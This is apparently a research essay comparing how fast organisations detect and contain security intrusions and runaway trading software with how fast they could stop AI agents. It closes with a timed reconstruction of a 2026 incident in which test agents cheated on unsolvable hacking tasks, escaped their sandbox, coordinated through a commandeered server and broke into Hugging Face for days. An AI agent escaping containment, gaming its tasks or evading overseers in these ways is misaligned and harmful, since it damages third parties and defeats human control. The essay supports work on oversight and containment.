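Cybersecurity has the best data on how long organisations take to respond. CrowdStrike (2026) publishes breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it benefits when customers worry about fast attacks. Mandiant, a security business owned by Google, uses its own investigations to report dwell time, the time an intruder is present before being detected, in *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). IBM sponsors a yearly study of data breaches, the latest of which covers 602 organisations, according to its *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) summarises the results.

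| Interval | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest breakout in 2025 | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Average breakout by criminals in 2025 | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Median dwell time in 2025 | 14 days | Mandiant |
| Median dwell time for espionage in 2025 | 122 days | Mandiant |
| Average time to identify a breach | 183 days | SecureWorld |
| Average time from identification to containment | 64 days | SecureWorld |

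In IBM's study, detection accounts for 74% of the total time. Its average is much longer than Mandiant's median, partly because the two studied different organisations and partly because a few very long intrusions raise an average but hardly affect a median. Intrusions that used Brickstorm, a tool that hides on network equipment, lasted an average of 393 days before detection. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in is deleted long before investigators arrive.

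A short dwell time doesn't always mean that defenders found the intrusion themselves. Organisations found the first evidence in 52% of Mandiant's cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment, the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time. An agent that has gone wrong has no such reason to reveal itself.

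The median dwell time is about 700 times the average breakout time. The two figures come from different sets of attacks, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. If a company takes two weeks to notice an intruder, an AI agent that reached a second machine instantly would gain only 29 minutes. Extra speed is much more useful against a company that notices quickly. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) describes a common industry target of one minute to detect an attack, ten to investigate it and 60 to remedy it. An average criminal could still reach a second machine before a team that met this target had finished. The engineer in the storage case lost every database despite finishing in 20 minutes, which would be excellent by this standard.

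These breakout figures mostly describe human criminals using automated tools, not AI agents. CrowdStrike says AI is helping attackers move faster, and its figures imply an average breakout time of about 48 minutes in 2024. Mandiant, however, does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames most of them on ordinary human and systemic failures. IBM's study classified a quarter of malicious breaches as AI-enabled, but nearly half of those involved deepfake impersonation, which helps criminals deceive people and is little evidence of how fast they move inside a network.

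Some criminals break into networks and pass the access on to others. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The drop mostly reflects a change in business arrangements rather than faster work. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so nobody has to look for a buyer afterwards. Defenders no longer have hours in which to treat the first break-in as a minor infection.

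### Permission to act

A team that has identified a problem may still hesitate to shut down the affected system, because a shutdown can be expensive. CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* quotes Paul Nguyen, who runs a security start-up, on shutting down the chief executive's email: "you're worried about getting fired." He wants companies to give security teams more power to act immediately. Most of the people CRN quotes sell products that would automate such decisions, but the fear Nguyen describes is reasonable. An employee who shuts down a healthy system causes a visible loss, and waiting for a manager's approval lets them share the blame.

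The problem is worse for power grids and hospitals, which can't easily shut down their systems. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) imagine a grid operator that uses an AI assistant from an outside supplier. An attacker corrupts the documents the assistant consults, and it recommends an unsafe but plausible change, which a tired human operator accepts. Other tools then reuse the bad information. Containment is delayed while the grid operator and the supplier work out which of them is responsible for the assistant. Thapa and colleagues recommend judging such systems partly by the time from detection to containment, which would at least show this delay.

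The last step, execution, is usually quick if defenders still control their own systems. But ransomware groups increasingly attack backups and the services that manage logins, and Mandiant reports cases in which defenders lost access to their own emergency accounts. A team in that position may be unable to act even when it knows what to do and has permission to do it.

### The patching race

Fixing known flaws before an attack begins is slower work. When a supplier discloses a security flaw and releases a patch, each company that uses the software has to install the patch before an attacker exploits the flaw. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an article on the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of breaches, reports that exploited flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in. The security company Tenable (2026) reports that exploited flaws began 31% of breaches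 in the study, and that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. CPO Magazine reports that organisations patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack.

Attackers often exploit a vulnerability before a patch is released. Kutscher puts the first exploitation at about seven days before the patch, on average. CrowdStrike says that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, which must refer only to vulnerabilities that were exploited at all. Faster patching can't prevent those first attacks, but it can protect everyone the attackers haven't reached yet. Taking 43 days to patch gives attackers plenty of time to reach more targets.

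Verizon's figures end in October 2025, before AI tools sharply increased the number of security flaws people find. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

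That steady share still amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws, roughly twice as many as the year before. Companies have to guess which flaws will be exploited and which they can ignore. The people who write the patches are struggling too. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

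On 21 October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

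By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The case is evidence that a usable flaw and capable AI don't automatically produce a catastrophe within days. But intruders go unnoticed for a median of fourteen days, so some successful attacks may not have been discovered after only five. The sites that limited access reduced their exposure without waiting to learn whether anyone was attacking them.

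### Reporting to the authorities

Governments usually learn about an incident from the company involved, so they start responding later than the company does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

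The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. It allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as a model copying its own weights to an outside machine, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

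All of these deadlines start after detection, which is usually the longest stage. If a developer took Mandiant's median of 14 days to notice a problem and then used the full 15 days California's law allows, the state would hear about it 29 days after it began. The laws also leave out many incidents. For example, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer qualify separately. Such reports can help officials warn other companies and spot patterns, but the agent will normally have finished, or its developer will have stopped it, long before anyone in government reads about it.

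Outside investigators could in principle notice a problem that a company missed or kept quiet about. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting loss of control from open sources such as public code, internet records and conversations that users post online. They conclude that such work takes hours, days or weeks and cannot by itself detect loss of control in real time. The most revealing evidence, such as a model's internal logs and a cloud provider's billing records, is private, so investigators have to piece together what is public. They then have to rule out a human hacker, an ordinary malfunction and a company exaggerating what its AI can do.

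Bollinger and colleagues think software should do the first sorting, with people judging what it finds. Even at its present pace, open-source investigation could help with problems that develop slowly. They describe systems that drift beyond their instructions over months while the people in charge check less and less of the work. No single day's records would look alarming, but an investigator who spent three weeks comparing this month's behaviour with last spring's might notice the drift before the operators did.

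## Flash crashes and high-frequency trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes, without any news to explain it, and then recovered almost as fast. Exchanges have long relied on software that trades faster than people can, and they keep a record of every order. The history of people trying to control software faster than themselves is therefore longer and more precise for trading than for AI agents. The trading programs were much simpler than today's agents, and none of those described below was trying to escape its operators.

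### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to insure against a fall. It trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange in Chicago. Two regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees contracts like the E-mini. The executive summary of their joint report, reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), gives the following sequence in New York time.

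Investors were already nervous about the Greek government's debts. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. A large order moves the price further when *liquidity*, the ready supply of buyers and sellers, is low.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. The company's software was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using methods that accounted for price and time.

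Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume. Waddell & Reed's software set its pace by volume, so it sold faster, even though many of the contracts it had already sold hadn't yet been bought by anyone who wanted to keep them.

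Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. In about the same fifteen seconds, the price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, said the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, count 36 minutes for the whole episode, with prices falling for 13 minutes and recovering for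 23.

A CME program stopped the market automatically at 2:45:28, carrying out a decision CME had made in advance. The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out why prices were falling, but it left plenty of time for new offers to arrive.

Waddell & Reed's software had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it kept selling until about 2:51. More than half of its sales came after the pause, at a faster rate than before, while the price was rising. These later sales did far less damage because there were enough buyers.

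### Shares for a cent

The E-mini was already recovering when many individual shares began their worst falls. Trading firms had built automatic pauses into their systems, and the sudden drop triggered many of them at once. People then had to decide whether to switch the systems back on. They worried that the prices were wrong, that exchanges would cancel some of their trades, or that there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms withdrew from the market completely. Others traded by hand but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume.

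Each firm had good reason to pause, but together they left hardly anyone to buy. Customers' orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes". These were token offers, far from the real price, posted by market makers (firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell) because the rules required them to always quote a price. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, report that shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50.

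After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body agreed to cancel every trade made at a price at least 60% away from the share's or fund's 2:40 price. They cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds. Sales at half the 2:40 price still stood, and traders complained that the process was opaque. Being able to cancel trades limited the damage, but the exchanges and the brokers' body chose the cut-off only afterwards, and uncertainty about which trades they would cancel had helped keep buyers away during the crash.

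### Five months, and five years

The investigation took much longer than the crash. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their main findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. An advisory committee published its recommendations in February 2011. By then, most of the people affected had recovered their money or stopped trying to.

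In April 2015 police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis on his own account. The CFTC (2015) accused him of "spoofing", placing orders he did not intend to fill to mislead others about supply and demand. His program placed four to six very large sell orders just far enough from the current price to avoid a sale, and moved them whenever the price moved. The CFTC alleged that he used the program on more than 400 trading days and that his manipulation continued until at least 6 April 2015, almost five years after the crash.

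The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted the allegations and that a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. On the day of the crash, his program changed its orders over 81,000 times and sold 81 contracts. At their height, the orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell. Although everyone in the market could see the orders and the exchange recorded them all, regulators took years to recognise what they meant.

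### Who or what caused it?

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential CFTC data to identify 16 high-frequency traders among the 15,422 accounts that traded E-minis that day. They conclude that these traders, who were the first suspects, did not cause the crash but did make it worse. The combined holdings of the 16 rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, either during the crash or on the three days before it. When a price was about to fall, their programs took the last offers at that price before slower traders could. The 179 ordinary market makers, by contrast, tended to buy while prices were still falling.

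This account also explains why the fast traders' speed helped so little. They would hold at most about 4,000 contracts, and the ordinary market makers about half that, while Waddell & Reed was selling 75,000. The fast traders bought and sold enormous volumes, but passing contracts along more quickly didn't create buyers who wanted to keep them.

Aldrich and colleagues support the regulators' explanation that a large order, sold clumsily, hit a market already under strain, even though the order's 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5% of the 5.1 million that changed hands that day. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, because orders as far from the current price as his have little or no effect on what happens next. He had also cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall. Sarao's admission doesn't settle whether he caused the crash, since a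 trader can admit to what he did without knowing how it affected everyone else.

Bart Yueshen, a finance professor, blames the crash on a breakdown in trading between markets. Traders normally keep the E-mini in line with SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, he writes that this trading faltered before prices collapsed, so the large seller had to rely on buyers in one market. He estimates that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. Yueshen and his co-author, Albert Menkveld, call their evidence suggestive in *The Flash Crash*, and Yueshen writes that the cause is still not understood.

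The five-second pause may be given too much credit for the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades reached the market later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and the recovery started immediately. Traders may have stayed away because they couldn't trust the prices on their screens, and returned once the labels showed that the reports were late. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so it is hard to tell whether the pause, the labels or both brought buyers back. Aldrich and colleagues describe the explanation based on labels as preliminary, and the pause may have allowed the labels to catch up.

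As a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The official report on a similar episode in US government bonds in October 2014 also found no clear single cause, according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*. If investigators with months to work and a record of every order can't agree on a cause, people in the middle of such an event have little hope of finding one, though the exchange could stop the fall without knowing the cause.

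### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

The 2010 crash involved thousands of traders. On 1 August 2012 a single firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost control of the system that sent its orders to the exchanges.

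In the days before, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran this system and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending a series of smaller ones. It was supposed to stop when these added up to the original order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked the total and had not tested Power Peg since.

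When the market opened at 9:30, Power Peg began responding to 212 small customer orders by sending millions of its own. Over about 45 minutes these produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute of trading.

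Knight had a warning an hour and a half before any of this. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, a failure that slower trading software would not have prevented.

Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts at the opening bell. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which source these came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no automatic alert, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. A limit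 that low might have caused false alarms, but even one a hundred times higher would have stopped the system in under a minute and a half.

Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They guessed that the new code was to blame, which was reasonable because the trouble began the day it went into use. They removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so customer orders now triggered it there too, and the losses grew faster.

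The technicians acted quickly on a mistaken diagnosis. Cutting the system off from the market would have worked whatever the cause, but would also have stopped Knight from serving its customers. The SEC found that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect the system. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

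An earlier mistake could have prompted Knight to write that guidance. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### Crashes that last less than a second

At Knight, people had time to intervene, although they made things worse. Most flash crashes end before anyone could respond. The data firm Nanex searched market records for "mini flash crashes", in which the price of one stock moves at least 0.8% in a single direction, up or down, over at least ten trades within 1.5 seconds.

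*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) found 18,520 ultrafast crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011. It argued that below a certain duration, about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes, the market shifts abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to an "all-machine phase" in which extreme events are frequent. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), warned that humans lose the ability to intervene in real time. People who worry about fast AI can cite these durations as measured thresholds below which machines act without human intervention.

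About a dozen mini flash crashes a day were still occurring in US shares, according to the 2017 paper *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*. Critics dispute the idea that machines reacting to each other cause them. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single large order moved the price by at least 0.5%, and in more than 40%, one order was enough to meet the 0.8% threshold. A person could have placed such an order. It would look like a rapid series of trades as it used up the offers at one price after another, even if nobody had reacted to anything.

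Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame market rules for mini flash crashes. US shares trade on many exchanges, and the rules protect only the best price on each. An intermarket sweep order lets a trader take offers on several exchanges without first checking for better prices elsewhere. According to Braun and colleagues, Golub, Keane and Poon found that such orders started about 68% of the events in their study.

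Braun and colleagues used data that recorded times only to the second, a serious limitation for events this short. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) repeated the work in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* with finer timing for 100 heavily traded stocks, and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines alone had 444 events on one day in January 2021, during a surge of buying that trapped investors who had bet against certain shares.

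Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell tended to widen before an event began, and that the largest price jumps came after relatively little trading. Both findings suggest that prices jump because offers are briefly scarce, and that it hardly matters whether a person or a program places the order. They didn't have the full list of standing offers, so they couldn't rule out other mechanisms.

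Johnson and colleagues are right that nobody can intervene in an event that lasts half a second. But that would be true even if a person's large order had started it, so the short duration doesn't show that machines caused it. The harm is also small. In the 2007–2008 data, the average move was about 1.5% in one stock. In a quarter of the events, the price had almost recovered after the next trade, though in about 30% it still hadn't recovered much many trades later. Markets have absorbed thousands of events that no human could have stopped. This counts against the view that anything faster than human reaction will eventually cause a catastrophe, although small accidents are a poor guide to large ones.

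### A lead of a few millionths of a second

High-frequency traders have long been faster than human traders, but they still spend fortunes trying to be faster than each other. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, explains why. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share of SPY for $100.00, and a jump in the E-mini then makes it worth $100.05. The market maker sends a message to withdraw the offer, while rivals who saw the same jump send messages to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the first message determines who gets the five cents, even if the next arrives only a microsecond later.

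If N equally fast firms take part, one is trying to withdraw the offer and the rest are trying to accept it, so

chance that the market maker loses = (N − 1)/N

With ten equally fast firms, the market maker loses the race nine times out of ten. It recovers the money by charging all its customers a little more to trade. Faster technology doesn't end the race. Budish and his colleagues found that the typical opportunity to profit from a price gap between the E-mini and SPY lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. One company reportedly spent $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

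Ordinary trading records show who won such races but not who lost. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained London Stock Exchange records that included failed messages, covering 43 trading days in 2015. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), they report about one race a minute for each large company's shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). They accounted for about a fifth of all trading volume, and six firms had more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change, but they estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's share markets.

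The value of a tiny lead depends on the exchange's rules. Budish and his colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, perhaps ten a second, in which the exchange treats all orders from the same interval as simultaneous and sets one price for everyone. Being faster then matters only if news arrives so late in an interval that the fast firm can respond before the auction and the slow one can't. The chance of this is the fast firm's lead divided by the length of the interval. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a one-millisecond lead, which wins every race under the present rules, would matter only 1% of the time, so firms would have to compete on price instead of speed.

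These races pit machines against machines of nearly the same speed, so they are a poor model for a contest between an agent and its operators. An agent that is already 16 minutes ahead of an engineer gains nothing from another microsecond. The races are a better model for contests where both sides are automated and only one can win, such as when an attacker's program and a defender's program race to reach the same flaw. A narrow lead could then decide the outcome, unless whoever runs the system makes both sides wait.

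### Do circuit breakers work?

Most exchanges have rejected regular auctions in favour of *circuit breakers*, rules that halt or slow trading when prices move too far. The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market in 2010, but the crash didn't trigger them. Within five weeks, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any stock in the S&P 500 whose price had moved 10% in five minutes. It later approved a system that also blocks trades outside a moving band of prices.

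The system of trading halts worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after falls in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Market makers price such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares in it, and that morning many of those shares either hadn't opened or had stopped trading. Many market makers couldn't tell what the funds were worth, so they stayed away. Some funds fell far below the value of their contents, resumed trading after a halt, and quickly triggered another.

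A halt in one place can therefore cause trouble in another that depends on it. After the 2010 crash, CME Group (2010) asked regulators for uniform limits and brief pauses across all US share markets. CME had an interest in presenting its own system as the model, but the events of 2015 support the case for coordination. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, if each ends with an organised reopening that brings buyers and sellers together.

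Traders who see a halt coming may also rush to sell before it takes effect, which can trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, it reached the second in a minute or two. The authorities suspended the system that night, after four days of trading. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues model the magnet effect and find that prices become more volatile as they approach a limit, which makes them more likely to hit it.

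Circuit breakers have worked better in the United States. The US market-wide breaker, which first triggers after a 7% fall, stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020. A review by exchanges and trading firms found that the halts worked as intended, with no significant magnet effect. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The risk of a magnet effect seems to depend a good deal on where the limits are set.

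### Central banks and AI traders

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee published *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. It warned that as AI becomes more capable, firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee described both as future risks and didn't report that either had happened. The second risk would be a much harder problem than Power Peg, because the system would benefit from the conditions that circuit breakers exist to prevent.

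One of the largest AI-related market shocks of 2025 came a week after the news that caused it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, and its low cost led investors to question how many expensive chips AI would need. On 27 January, Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, lost about $589 billion of its market value. Trading programs can react within microseconds, but the sell-off seems to have depended on people first deciding what the release meant.

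### How far markets resemble AI agents

Power Peg was much like the agent in the storage case, and a preset limit would have stopped either one sooner than any diagnosis could. A later section examines preset limits for agents.

Trading may be easier to halt and reverse than an AI agent's actions. Every E-mini order passes through one exchange, which can stop all trading by declining to match orders. An agent may be working on servers that belong to several companies, none of which can stop it everywhere. Traders have also agreed in advance to obey halts. A trade is only a ledger entry until the money moves, so exchanges can cancel it that evening, whereas nobody can unpublish a password. Exchanges cannot always reverse trades, however, as Knight's case shows.

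The most important difference is that nobody on 6 May was trying to defeat the halt. Waddell & Reed's software didn't try to sell elsewhere during those five seconds, and Power Peg didn't move to a new server when technicians began removing code. In the magnet effect, people adjust to a halt when they can profit from it, but they do so by selling earlier, and the halt still stops them when it comes. A capable agent could try to keep working through an account or a machine that the halt doesn't cover. Sarao comes closest to such an opponent in these cases. He misled other traders for years even though he had to work within the exchange's rules about who could send orders.

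A company can gain some of the exchange's advantages by routing all of an agent's actions through one system that the company controls. It could then stop the agent the way CME stopped trading in the E-mini. Knight already had such a system, because the faulty orders all left through the same eight servers, but it had no rule for when to shut them off.

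## Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, timed step by step

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing agents in sealed environments. The agents were supposed to reach anything outside only through services that OpenAI controlled. That gave OpenAI control much like that of an exchange, which can stop trading because every order passes through its computers. The agents got out through one of those services and broke into another company, and OpenAI took nine days to find out.

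The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a set of 898 security challenges in which a model must break into a program through one particular flaw. Of these, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such a task looked for ways to cheat, and some reasoned that Hugging Face might hold something useful. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

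Two long accounts cover the incident. OpenAI's technical report lists events to the minute. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers, one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts and messages. They did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the company's own account is the main evidence for what its staff knew and decided.

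### Three warnings before the break-in

On 26 May, agents in a training run reached the internet without permission. They were also leaving each other notes on an internal server. A team at OpenAI noticed both at around the same time, but the company reports no action in response.

Agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to that server at 20:15 on 26 June (all times are in UTC). A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, less than 28 hours later. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the evaluation.

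OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Hacking may have looked normal in a test of hacking, and it may have been hard to tell from an alert that the agents had moved from the target to the company's own systems. Whatever the reason, the first two stages of the response had worked, and a faster alert would only have brought the same advice sooner.

The evaluation ran for another seven days, until the agents' heavy use of the server crashed it late on 4 July. The next day, staff restoring the server found that the agents had taken it over. They opened a security incident, took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident was logged. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that agents were communicating with each other, although responders had seen the message board on 27 June.

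OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

### Agents and people, side by side

| Time (UTC) | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal server | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
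| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, which crashed | OpenAI found the takeover and shut the server down |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | No recorded response |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First obtained internal data from Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First ran a command on a Hugging Face machine | No recorded response |
| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Had administrator access across several clusters of machines | No recorded response |
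| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action against Hugging Face | Hugging Face had cut off the agents' network access |
| 16 July | Still had access to OpenAI's internal server | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Were extending their access inside OpenAI | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI |
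| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in |

Many of these events fell on a weekend. 27 June and 11 July were Saturdays, and 5, 12 and 19 July were Sundays. This may be partly chance, but unlike most security teams, agents work at the same pace all week. On 27 June, the decision fell to whoever was on call.

### From one machine to administrator in under 13 hours

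In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters. They eventually ran commands on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents did not start especially fast by the standards of human criminals. OpenAI records the first command at 16:07 and confirmation from several machines at 17:58, nearly two hours later. CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminals in 2025 was 29 minutes. The comparison is loose, because CrowdStrike measures a slightly different step and the agents may have reached the second machine before the log entry. But it gives no sign that the agents moved faster than anything defenders had seen before.

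They did have the weekend almost to themselves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real signals from daily noise, flagged the intrusion. The repairs it lists include a change to ensure that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". This implies that the system caught the signals that weekend but didn't urgently alert anyone.

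The agents found some of Hugging Face's most valuable credentials at 19:32 on Saturday, about three and a half hours after their first command. They copied the source code at 00:50 on Monday and took their last recorded action early that afternoon. Cutting off their access at 19:00 on Saturday would have protected both the credentials and the code, and doing so on Sunday evening would still have protected the code.

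Hugging Face still did much better than most companies. It ended the intrusion less than 58 hours after the agents first obtained internal data, while the median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 data went undetected for 14 days. Luck also helped, because the attack was already fading when the defenders shut it out. METR found that a large share of the agents, including every main coordinator of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July because their runs had ended. Nobody knows why so many ended together.

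### Less than three actions a minute

Hugging Face published its reconstruction of the attack on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A passage quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, gives about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is a little under 108 hours, so

17,600 actions / 107.8 hours ≈ 163 per hour ≈ 2.7 per minute

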